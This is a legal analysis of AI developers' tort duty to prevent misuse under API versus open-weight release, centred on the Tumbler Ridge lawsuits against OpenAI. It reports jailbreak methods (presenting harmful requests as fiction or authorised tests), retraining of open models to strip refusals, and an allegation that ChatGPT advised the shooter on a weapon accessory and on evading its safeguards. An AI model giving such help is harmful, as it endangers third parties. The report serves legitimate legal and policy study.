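# How control over access to an AI model affects its developer's legal duty to prevent misuse

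## What developers control after release, and when one party answers for another's acts

Developers can give the public access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model in two main ways. Under API access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Under open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and alter it. People can use either kind of model to injure others. In the United States, a victim who sues the developer relies mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made state law on compensation for injuries. The victim usually has to show first that the developer had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others.

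Suppose a man wants a program that will lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom. He first asks a model behind an API. The developer's filter may block the answer, a log records his request, an employee may read the log, and the developer can close his account. He then downloads a comparable open-weight model and runs it on his own machines. If that model refuses, he can retrain it until it complies. Its developer never learns of the request and has no account to close. The hospital suffers the same damage whichever model writes the program, but only the first developer had the means to stop him. Does the power to stop a user create a duty to use it? If so, can a developer avoid that duty by publishing the weights and so giving up the power?

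### What a developer can do before, during and after use

A developer that offers a model through an API can control access before a user sends the first request. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) describes how a developer can check a user's age or professional identity and reserve some capabilities for people who pass. While the user works, automated systems and human reviewers can look for suspicious requests and patterns of use, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, for instance by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised safety test. Many developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API by training it further on their own examples. The developer can monitor this process for attempts to remove the safeguards.

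A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can still act after release. It can revoke a user's access by closing an account or withdrawing a key. This also cuts off any customised versions the user has built, because those are on the developer's servers too. When the developer finds a flaw, it can change the model or the filters for every user at once.

An open-weight developer can control its model only before releasing the weights, by testing it, training it to refuse dangerous requests, or deciding not to release it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that attackers could do with them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, 2025). OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

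Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. They write that developers of released weights cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source. Users can choose whether to install a corrected version, and criminals have no reason to do so. But the framework also says that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced wrongdoers.

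A developer can try to keep some control over a released model by attaching licence conditions to the download, but most popular models carry few. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4 percent of the top 500 open-weight models. Licences that meet the standard definition of open source cannot restrict what people use the software for. Even a stricter licence gives the developer only a claim for breach, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will rarely know when someone has breached the licence.

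When a developer releases an open model, some control passes to the companies that host it for paying customers. These companies can filter requests, log use and cut off customers, much as the original developer could have. Someone who runs the model on their own machines doesn't go through a host, so these controls don't apply to them.

Restricted release falls between API access and open-weight release, and gives different people different degrees of access. Ramakrishnan distinguishes structured release, in which vetted researchers or companies might receive the weights while the public gets only an API, from staged release, in which access widens over time. Staged release lets the operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before everyone else has the model. OpenAI released a small language model in February 2019 and held back larger versions because it feared misuse.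 In 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly. A developer that gives a copy of its weights to a single university knows who holds the copy and can set terms by contract, but it cannot watch each use or switch the copy off. Control therefore comes in degrees, and a court that ties duty to control has to decide how much control is enough to create a duty.

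API control is also far from complete. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts. Filters also can't detect some kinds of misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a novice who learns to program from an excellent AI tutor and then uses the skill to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The lessons would look the same as any other student's. Ramakrishnan nonetheless judges that API safeguards give substantial protection. That matters for a negligence claim because the law requires a developer only to take reasonable precautions, not to prevent every misuse.

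### Negligence when the victim is a stranger

The hospital in the example has no contract with either developer, so it would most naturally sue for negligence, the general tort of carelessness. A plaintiff must prove four elements, which the legal scholar Bryan Choi sets out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024): a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the injury, and an injury of a kind that the law compensates.

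Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. American courts often explain it by a comparison that Judge Learned Hand put into algebra in 1947. A person is careless to omit a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose that an extra filter would cost a developer $1 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million injury from 2 percent to 1 percent. The filter removes an expected loss of $5 million for $1 million, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. Juries seldom have such figures, and they weigh the same considerations by judgment.

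The burden of a safeguard includes what legitimate users lose as well as the developer's expenses. A filter that blocks malicious code will also block some people who defend networks, and blocking all answers about drug doses will deprive many patients of information in order to stop a few people from misusing it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability (liability without fault) largely because a court applying negligence can count such benefits to outsiders when it decides whether the developer's choice was justified.

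The comparison differs between API and open-weight release. For an API developer whose staff already hold clear evidence against one user, closing the account is almost no burden. An open-weight developer has no equivalent precaution, so the comparison has to be applied to the decision to publish. The burden is then everything the public would lose if the weights stayed private. The benefits Tse and colleagues list are independent audits, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, and local use where sensitive data cannot leave the premises.

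Causation has two parts. The plaintiff must first show that the injury would not have happened without the careless act. The court considers only the careless part of the defendant's conduct. If a driver going 40 miles an hour hits a child where 30 was reasonable, the court asks whether the child would have been hurt at 30. If a developer failed to ban a user, the court would ask whether a ban would have prevented the harm, or whether the user would have opened another account or downloaded an open model instead.

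The causal link must also be close enough. Courts sometimes treat a criminal who chooses to misuse a model as an intervening cause that ends the developer's responsibility. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the modern trend is for courts to do this only when the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies publish warnings about misuse of their own models, which makes it hard for them to argue that it was unforeseeable.

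Physical injury and property damage satisfy the last element. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss, as Choi notes, so a shooting victim has a simpler case than a business that lost customers.

A developer can lose on every one of these points and still win the case if it had no duty. The judge decides whether a duty existed and can dismiss the claim before a jury hears how careless the developer was. In most negligence cases nobody disputes duty, but Choi identifies an important exception for claims that a defendant should have stopped someone else from doing harm.

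### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

The usual starting point for that exception is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes Restatements to set out judge-made law as rules. A Restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it. Iowa's courts adopted this one's approach to duty in 2009. That same year, Delaware's highest court declined to adopt any part of it, and Arizona's highest court has rejected its framework for duty.

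Under section 7 of the Restatement, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Under section 37, a person who has not created the risk has no duty to protect others from it, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In the standard illustration, a passer-by who sees a stranger's baby drowning in a puddle has no duty to save the child, even though he could do so easily and safely.

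American courts apply the same default to crime. One opinion on landlords reasons that it is unfair to hold private citizens liable for criminal acts they had no reason to expect. The opinion appears in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, part of a legal casebook.

Under section 19 of the Restatement, a person can be negligent because their own conduct foreseeably opens the way to someone else's misconduct, as when they lend a car to a drunk. Section 37 therefore does not govern every case in which a criminal does the final harm. Much depends on what counts as creating a risk, which the Restatement never defines. The tort scholar Jane Stapleton (2009), in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reconstructed the meaning from the illustrations in a 2005 draft. On this reading, a person creates a risk by an affirmative act that leaves others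 in more physical danger than they would have faced without it, such as supplying a product, serving alcohol or handing over a weapon. The duty exists even if the person does not know of the danger, but they can breach it only if the danger is foreseeable.

Stapleton points out that a court looks at the whole course of conduct, so an omission during a risky activity counts as part of that activity. For example, a driver's failure to brake is part of driving. An API developer's failure to close an account resembles a passer-by's failure to help if it is viewed alone, but it resembles the driver's failure if it is viewed as part of running a service that answers this user's requests. On the second view, the duty arises under section 7 without any special rule about control, and the developer's power to filter or ban users helps to show what reasonable care required.

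The driver comparison applies only if the service made the danger worse. A model that helped a user choose a weapon may have done so. If a user mentioned a plan and received no help or encouragement, the complaint is that the developer learned of a danger and kept quiet, which falls under section 37.

Publishing weights is an affirmative act, though the harm may follow years later. Stapleton's example is a neighbour who gives away a tin of contaminated food. Giving it away creates the risk, however long the tin stays in the cupboard. But if the neighbour took proper care at the time and discovered the contamination only afterwards, section 7 may require nothing more. Any duty to warn would then have to come from another rule, such as section 39, which requires people to limit a continuing danger that their earlier conduct created. An open-weight developer could meet that duty only with the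 means it has left, such as a public warning.

Where the defendant did not create the risk, the plaintiff needs an exception to apply. The exceptions are affirmative duties, which require someone to protect another person from a danger they did not create. Schwartz and Appel (2011) go through these duties section by section in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*. Both practised at a firm that defends companies, and they objected to several of the rules as too broad, but their summary is a convenient guide.

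Section 40 covers special relationships with the victim, such as an innkeeper's with a guest or a school's with its students. A stranger whom a chatbot user attacks has no such relationship with the developer. Section 41 covers special relationships with the wrongdoer. It lists parents of dependent children, custodians of people in their charge, employers, and mental-health professionals. Plaintiffs in AI cases find the last example, a professional's duty concerning dangerous patients, the most useful. Sections 42 and 43 cover undertakings. Someone who takes on a protective task, such as a community group that offers to clear the ice outside a shop, can owe care to the people the task protects, including third parties, if further conditions are met.

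None of these rules is a test of how much power the defendant had. Stapleton argues that a term like "special relationship" describes the outcome of a policy debate, and that a court facing a new claim has to conduct that debate itself. A plaintiff can therefore cite a developer's technical ability to cut off a user as a reason to recognise a special relationship, but that ability does not establish one.

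### No-duty rulings, and liability for knowing help

Even a defendant that created a risk can avoid liability through a no-duty ruling, in which a judge decides on policy grounds that a whole class of negligence claims may not go to a jury. The Restatement's commentary on section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, gives the reasoning. Selling cars and guns is ordinary business, and every seller can foresee that some buyers will behave badly. If each injury led to a jury trial over whether the seller had screened its customers well enough, juries would in effect be judging the business itself. Judges therefore first consider whether such claims should be allowed at all. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check that their customers have valid driving licences.

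AI developers would like the same treatment, but it is unsettled whether they will get it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, that states have differed widely on the question, and that they may differ similarly over AI. Ramakrishnan reports that some in the industry believe developers should incur no liability for misuse, and calls that position indefensible in law and in policy. But Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may need to narrow the duty in many contexts, since nobody can foresee or insure against every use of a general-purpose model.

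Aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to another person's wrong, is a separate basis for liability. The plaintiff does not have to establish a duty of care, but must show that the developer knew of the wrong and helped with it, not just that it was careless. A general awareness that some users will commit crimes is much weaker than knowledge of what a particular user is doing.

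### Five theories of a developer's duty

There are at least five ways to argue from these rules that a developer should answer for its users' violence, and a plaintiff can plead several of them together. The names below are this report's own, and courts do not use them as a set. The following sections test each theory against cases and statutes.

Under the *relationship theory*, a developer has a duty because its relationship with the user lets it control the user's conduct. The user has an account, accepts terms of use, may talk to the model every day, and can lose access at any moment. This would put the developer in the same category as the custodians and therapists in section 41. The theory's weakness is that a custodian can restrain a person, while a developer can only withdraw a tool, after which the person can still act. The theory fails if courts require power over the person, or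 if they have refused to find a special relationship between other businesses and customers those businesses could cut off. An open-weight developer has no continuing relationship with its users, so it would owe no duty under this theory.

Under the *knowledge theory*, a developer has a duty once it knows that a particular user is dangerous and can act on that knowledge. This requires less than the relationship theory, because an ordinary commercial relationship is enough, and less than aiding and abetting, because the developer need not have helped the user. Its appeal is that developers do not have to suspect everyone. But it also gives them an incentive not to monitor users, because a developer that never reviews its logs never acquires the knowledge that creates the duty. Decisions finding no duty where a defendant knew of a specific danger and could easily have acted would be strong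 evidence against the theory. The theory almost never applies to open-weight models, because the developer cannot observe users or stop them.

Under the *best-position theory*, whoever is best placed to prevent a harm must do so, even without knowing of a particular wrongdoer. The economic argument for this rule is that putting responsibility on the party with the cheapest precaution prevents the most harm for the least money. The drowning baby is a difficulty for the theory, because the passer-by is better placed than anyone to save the baby but has no duty to do so. The theory holds only if there are cases in which the ability to prevent harm created a duty by itself. If courts consider that ability only after finding a duty on some other ground, it bears only on breach, and the theory is wrong. For open weights, the theory's result depends on timing, since no one is better placed than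 the developer to prevent misuse just before publication, but the developer is badly placed to prevent it afterwards.

Many developers already monitor their users and ban some of them. Under the *undertaking theory*, a developer that begins such work must do it with reasonable care, as must the group that offered to clear the ice. The main obstacle is that section 43 also requires the plaintiff to show, broadly, that the careless work increased the danger, that somebody relied on it, or that the developer had taken over a duty another party already owed to the victim. A stranger who has never heard of the developer's safety team did not rely on it, and a failed ban usually leaves the victim no worse off than no ban at all. The theory will reach few cases if courts insist on these conditions, but if they relax them, a developer that monitors carelessly could face more liability than one that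 never monitored. The theory does not apply to a developer that publishes weights and makes no promise to police their use, because it has not undertaken any such work.

The *risk-creation theory* treats making a dangerous model available as itself the risky act under sections 7 and 19, so the developer's duty doesn't depend on later control. API and open-weight developers both owe reasonable care, and an open-weight developer has reason to be more cautious before release because it cannot intervene afterwards. The theory could fail if courts issue no-duty rulings for developers, as some have for the makers of other lawful products that criminals misuse. It could also fail in a particular case if the release added no danger. Stapleton's test compares the world with the act to the world without it, so if equally capable models were already free to download, a developer can argue that one more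 left the hospital no less safe than before.

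## Tumbler Ridge: a banned account and no call to the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are suing the company in California. Few cases will support the relationship and knowledge theories better than this one. OpenAI could close her account, and people at the company had read what she wrote, whereas the developer of an open-weight model would have known nothing about her.

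### What OpenAI confirms and what the plaintiffs allege

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI confirms that it closed the account that month. It also says it considered alerting the police but did not (Associated Press, 2026). It says the conversations fell short of its threshold for a referral. According to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, that threshold requires evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

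The parties disagree about who made the decision and why. Some employees thought Van Rootselaar meant to commit real violence and urged senior leaders to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Peak. The plaintiffs go further, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team took no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in it. In his quoted statement, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a report. The alleged recommendation matters more to the knowledge theory, which depends on what the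 company knew rather than its motives for keeping quiet.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the shooting. On 10 February she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She injured 27 others.

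OpenAI then contacted the police. On 6 March a Canadian judge ordered it to produce the records of both accounts. The officer who applied for the order wrote that, as far as he knew, the company was not under investigation for the offence, CFJC Today reported. That spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The letter does not establish a legal duty, since people often regret failing to give help that the law did not require. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up procedures for referring threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

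The parties also disagree about what ChatGPT told her. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot advised her on improving a weapon accessory she had made and explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction. OpenAI answers that the plaintiffs have quoted selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also says she complained about a newer version in autumn 2025, after a series of safety messages, and said she would switch to another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. These figures come from a court filing described in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* ("OpenAI seeks dismissal of school shooting lawsuit, says it has no duty to warn police") (2026).

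### The claims

The mother of a badly wounded girl was the first to sue OpenAI, on 9 March, in British Columbia's Supreme Court. Seven families, including hers, sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits and said it had walked away from mediation.

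British Columbia and the local school board filed their own complaint on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The complaint's eight claims have the same headings, in the same order, as the first eight in one of the families' complaints. Six of them are closely related to the theories of duty set out earlier.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | Theory it draws on |
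|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a report, and leaders declined | Relationship, knowledge |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had removed for violent misuse | Knowledge, risk creation |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept serving her despite what it knew, which amounted to substantial help | None: the claim needs knowing help, not a duty |
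| Failure to warn users and the public | OpenAI gave no warning of known risks | Risk creation |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI said publicly that it would detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly | Undertaking |
| Negligent design | OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold users' attention and validate them, without reliable refusals | Risk creation |

The second account weakens two of these claims. Negligent entrustment means supplying a thing to someone who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. If OpenAI did not recognise the returning user, the plaintiffs have to argue that it should have. Aiding and abetting is harder to prove because it requires actual knowledge. The plaintiffs allege that knowledge "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a party expects to prove but cannot yet. Doe v. OpenAI, where the company closed a user's account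 and then restored it, is a closer test of the undertaking claim.

The province wants to recover what it has spent on policing, health care, trauma services, and demolishing and replacing the school. It faces an obstacle that the families do not, because American courts often refuse to let a government recover the ordinary cost of public services from whoever made them necessary. Sharma notes that the complaint repeatedly calls the costs "extraordinary, non-recurring", and infers that its drafters expect this defence. British Columbia passed statutes that gave it a direct right to sue tobacco and opioid companies to recover public money. Its complaint against OpenAI cites no such statute and relies on California's judge-made law.

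### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI argues first that the cases belong in Canada. Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American court can dismiss a case that is properly before it if a foreign court could hear it adequately and both convenience and the public interest strongly favour the foreign court. In its motion, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI says the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are all in British Columbia, beyond a California court's power to summon them. In filings quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), it says the shooting also raises questions about the province's own policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

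OpenAI can also use that list of institutions to contest causation, arguing that several local bodies had their own chances to prevent the shooting and that a report in June 2025 might have changed nothing. British Columbia's complaint, however, asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026).

The forum argument is weaker here than it would be in most foreign disasters, because the evidence about the internal debate is at a company headquartered in California and the government whose interests OpenAI invokes has itself chosen to sue in San Francisco. Meanwhile, OpenAI has asked a court in British Columbia to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

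OpenAI also argues in its motion that it owed no duty. It contends that no law required it to tell the police about Van Rootselaar's conversations or crimes. It denies having the special duty of a psychotherapist, which it says arises when a patient explicitly threatens a specific target, IT之家 reports. A version of the motion with most of the redactions removed appeared on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it.

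The motions were still pending at that point. In her latest order, dated 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs. She ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons or explosives and other narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She explained that ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental-health problems were a central issue. Those responses are something OpenAI's product did, so her explanation points to the risk-creation theory as much as to any failure to report.

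Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act restricts when a provider may disclose its customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. If it does not apply, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that federal privacy law prevented it from calling the police. The order concerned sealing, so it settles neither point for the trial. The plaintiffs were due to file amended complaints on 8 December that quote the logs at length (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). An amended complaint normally replaces the old one, so OpenAI may have to renew its motions.

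### Tarasoff: what the therapist knew and could control

The plaintiffs build their main claim on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They detained him but thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

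The court started from the usual rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn those it endangers. It then applied the exception for special relationships, holding that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough even though the therapists had no relationship with the victim. It relied partly on older cases that held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. Under its rule, a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

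The therapists objected that nobody can predict violence reliably and that patients will not confide in someone who may report them. The court replied that therapists need only meet their profession's standard, not make perfect predictions. It also held that confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger to others.

Control played a modest part in Tarasoff. Poddar lived at home and could stop attending therapy whenever he liked. The therapists could have started the process of committing him to hospital, but a California statute gave them immunity for not doing so, and their remaining duty was to protect the victim by other means. Tarasoff therefore required much less than custody, which helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. If it had required custody, a company that can only close an account could easily defend itself.

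The same decision counts against the knowledge theory. Tarasoff's parents also sued the campus police, who had heard about the threat, detained Poddar and released him. The court ruled that the officers had no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or his victim. The officers knew of a specific danger and could have passed on a warning with almost no effort, so if knowledge and an easy opportunity to act were enough to create a duty, the claim against them should have survived.

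Unlike OpenAI, the psychologist in Tarasoff told the police. They did nothing effective, and his employer still faced a claim because nobody had warned the woman in danger. It is unclear whom OpenAI could have warned. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a juvenile offender had said that, if released, he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. The county released him into his mother's care, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The parents argued that the county should have warned the local police, among others. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because the threat was to children in general and not to an identifiable victim.

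California's legislature took a similar approach in 1985, when it limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose, and four that recognise neither. Some courts require only that the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer link between the danger and a particular victim.

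Thompson is therefore a serious problem for the plaintiffs, perhaps a bigger one than the difference between a chatbot company and a clinic. They may be able to overcome it if family members, classmates or the school are identifiable from the logs, and their use of the phrase "real people" suggests that they will try.

### Brown: the relationship comes first

The California Supreme Court held in Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021) that a judge cannot skip the question of relationship and ask directly whether a duty would be good policy. Skipping it would have helped the knowledge and best-position theories, because the policy factors include how foreseeable the harm was and how easy it would have been to prevent.

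Three young athletes had sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, and the United States Olympic Committee, which could set conditions for USA Taekwondo, over sexual abuse by their coach. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court must first find a special relationship or some other recognised ground for an affirmative duty. If it finds one, it then weighs the factors from Rowland v. Christian (1968), which include how foreseeable and certain the injury was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. These factors can limit or remove an existing duty, but they cannot create one.

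The athletes lost against the Olympic Committee, which had no special relationship with them or with the coach. Its authority over USA Taekwondo gave it some power to improve their safety, but that power did not create a legal duty. The decision is close to a direct rejection of the best-position theory, at least in California cases where the defendant did not create the danger.

The athletes fared better against USA Taekwondo, and that part of the case helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. The Court of Appeal found a special relationship between the organisation and the coach because coaches had to register with it to take part in its competitions, and it could make rules to protect athletes and bar coaches who broke them. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place. The power to exclude someone from an activity can therefore support a special relationship, and OpenAI has such a power because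 it can ban users from ChatGPT.

The similarity has limits. USA Taekwondo ran the activity in which the coach met his victims, so barring him would have reduced his access to athletes. Closing a ChatGPT account removes a source of advice and encouragement, but the user remains at home, in the same town as her victims.

The plaintiffs can satisfy the first step of Brown in other ways. They can argue that OpenAI undertook to protect the public. They can also argue that ChatGPT's answers made the danger worse, so that the ordinary duty not to create risks applies and they do not need a special relationship. Much of that second argument will depend on the chat logs.

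### Where a chatbot company resembles a therapist

People privately tell chatbots, over many months, things they might otherwise tell a therapist. Van Rootselaar apparently discussed her mental health. OpenAI's record of a user's conversations is more complete than a clinician's notes because it includes every word both sides wrote. OpenAI could also take several of the steps the court expected of the Tarasoff therapists, including calling the police.

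But a therapist takes on a particular patient, examines them, and draws on training and a professional standard. OpenAI doesn't choose ChatGPT's users, and an employee who reviews a flagged account reads text from a stranger, with no established professional standard for judging it. Lior points out that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and doubts that content moderators can do better.

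The number of users also matters in law. Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court (2018) concerned a student who stabbed a classmate in a laboratory. The California Supreme Court said that in a special relationship, one party usually depends on the other for protection, and the other has superior control. The relationship also has boundaries, so the duty is owed to a limited community rather than the public at large. A service open to anyone with an email address has few such boundaries.

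Scale also produces false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and an automated filter catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the harmless cases, such as novelists and people describing a film. But if reviewers must report whenever there is doubt, the police will receive thousands of useless reports and will visit the homes of some harmless teenagers.

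This is a good argument against a duty to report every flag. It is less persuasive at Tumbler Ridge, where human reviewers had allegedly already singled out this user and concluded that the threat was credible. Calling the police about one such user is a small burden, but a fair assessment must count the burden of reporting everyone who looked equally dangerous in June 2025. How many accounts OpenAI's investigators escalated, and how often they recommended a report, may therefore be among the most useful facts in the litigation.

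Lior concludes that a duty to report is easier to justify for a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot than for a therapist, because the chatbot's users have weaker confidentiality rights than patients. This answers the therapists' old objection about confidentiality, but it does little to establish the special relationship that Brown requires. Confidence and trust are part of what makes a therapist's relationship with a patient special, and a chatbot company that owes its users less looks more like an ordinary business with customers.

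A California court could still extend Tarasoff to a narrow class of cases, in which trained company staff have actually concluded that a particular user threatens identifiable people. Lior favours a limited duty of roughly this kind. Such a duty would combine the relationship and knowledge theories, because the account would supply the relationship and the staff's conclusion would trigger the duty. Neither theory succeeds alone under current law, because knowledge did not make the police liable in Tarasoff and no California authority discussed here treats an online account as a special relationship.

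### If British Columbia's law applies

If the cases moved to Canada, Canadian law would probably govern them, but a California court might also apply Canadian law. California judges choose between two places' laws by asking whether the laws differ, whether each place has a real interest in applying its own, and which place's interest would suffer more if its law were not applied.

The leading Canadian decision on failures to act is Childs v. Desormeaux (2006). A couple held a party where guests brought their own alcohol. One guest drove away drunk and hit another car, killing one passenger and paralysing a teenager, Zoe Childs. Canada's Supreme Court held that the hosts owed her no duty. To establish a duty, a plaintiff must show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the relationship between the parties was close enough. The court then considers wider policy. When the defendant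 is accused of failing to act, foreseeable harm alone does not make the relationship close enough.

The court described three situations in which Canadian law does impose a duty to act. In the first, the defendant invites people into an obvious danger that it created or controls. The second is a relationship of supervision and control, such as a parent's with a child or a teacher's with a pupil. In the third, the defendant performs a public function or runs a business that carries implied responsibilities to the public.

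That last category gives the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs their best argument. Canadian law already requires a bar to protect other road users from its drunk customers. A bar profits from each drink, can watch the customer and can stop serving, and an API developer is in much the same position with its users. But a bar also supplies the alcohol that makes the customer dangerous, and it operates under detailed liquor laws. The comparison might convince a court if ChatGPT's answers helped or encouraged Van Rootselaar, but it would be weaker if the company only learned of her plans.

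Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J. (2018) adds a demanding test of foreseeability. Two teenagers who had been drinking took an unlocked car, with its keys inside, from a garage in a small Ontario town. The driver, who had no licence, crashed, and his passenger suffered a catastrophic brain injury. A jury found the garage partly to blame, but the Supreme Court reversed. The garage could perhaps have foreseen a theft, but the passenger needed evidence that it should have foreseen that an unsafe driver could physically injure someone like him. Courts must judge this by what the defendant knew or ought to have known at the time.

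OpenAI is more exposed on this point than the garage was. It removed the account because of violence, so nobody has to infer a risk of physical injury from a risk of theft. It can still argue that people who write about shootings seldom carry them out, and that eight months passed before the attack. Canadian law also has no settled equivalent of the Tarasoff duty. In Smith v. Jones (1999), the Supreme Court held that a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group can justify breaking even lawyer-client confidentiality, but it did not require disclosure. Moving the cases to Canada, as OpenAI has requested, may therefore help it legally as well as practically, though the tavern cases give the plaintiffs some support.

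### Florida State University, and what counts as knowing

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Bond reports that he had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, and that the state's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting. Victims have also sued the company, which has responded that it could not have known the gunman's plans.

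If that is right, the knowledge theory does not help the Florida plaintiffs. They would have to rely on what ChatGPT told the user, which is a risk-creation claim, or argue that OpenAI should have realised what he was planning. The second argument resembles Tarasoff, under which a therapist is liable for a danger that the profession's standards would have revealed. But the court applied that standard to therapists who already had a duty because of their relationship with the patient. It did not hold that failing to notice a danger creates a duty.

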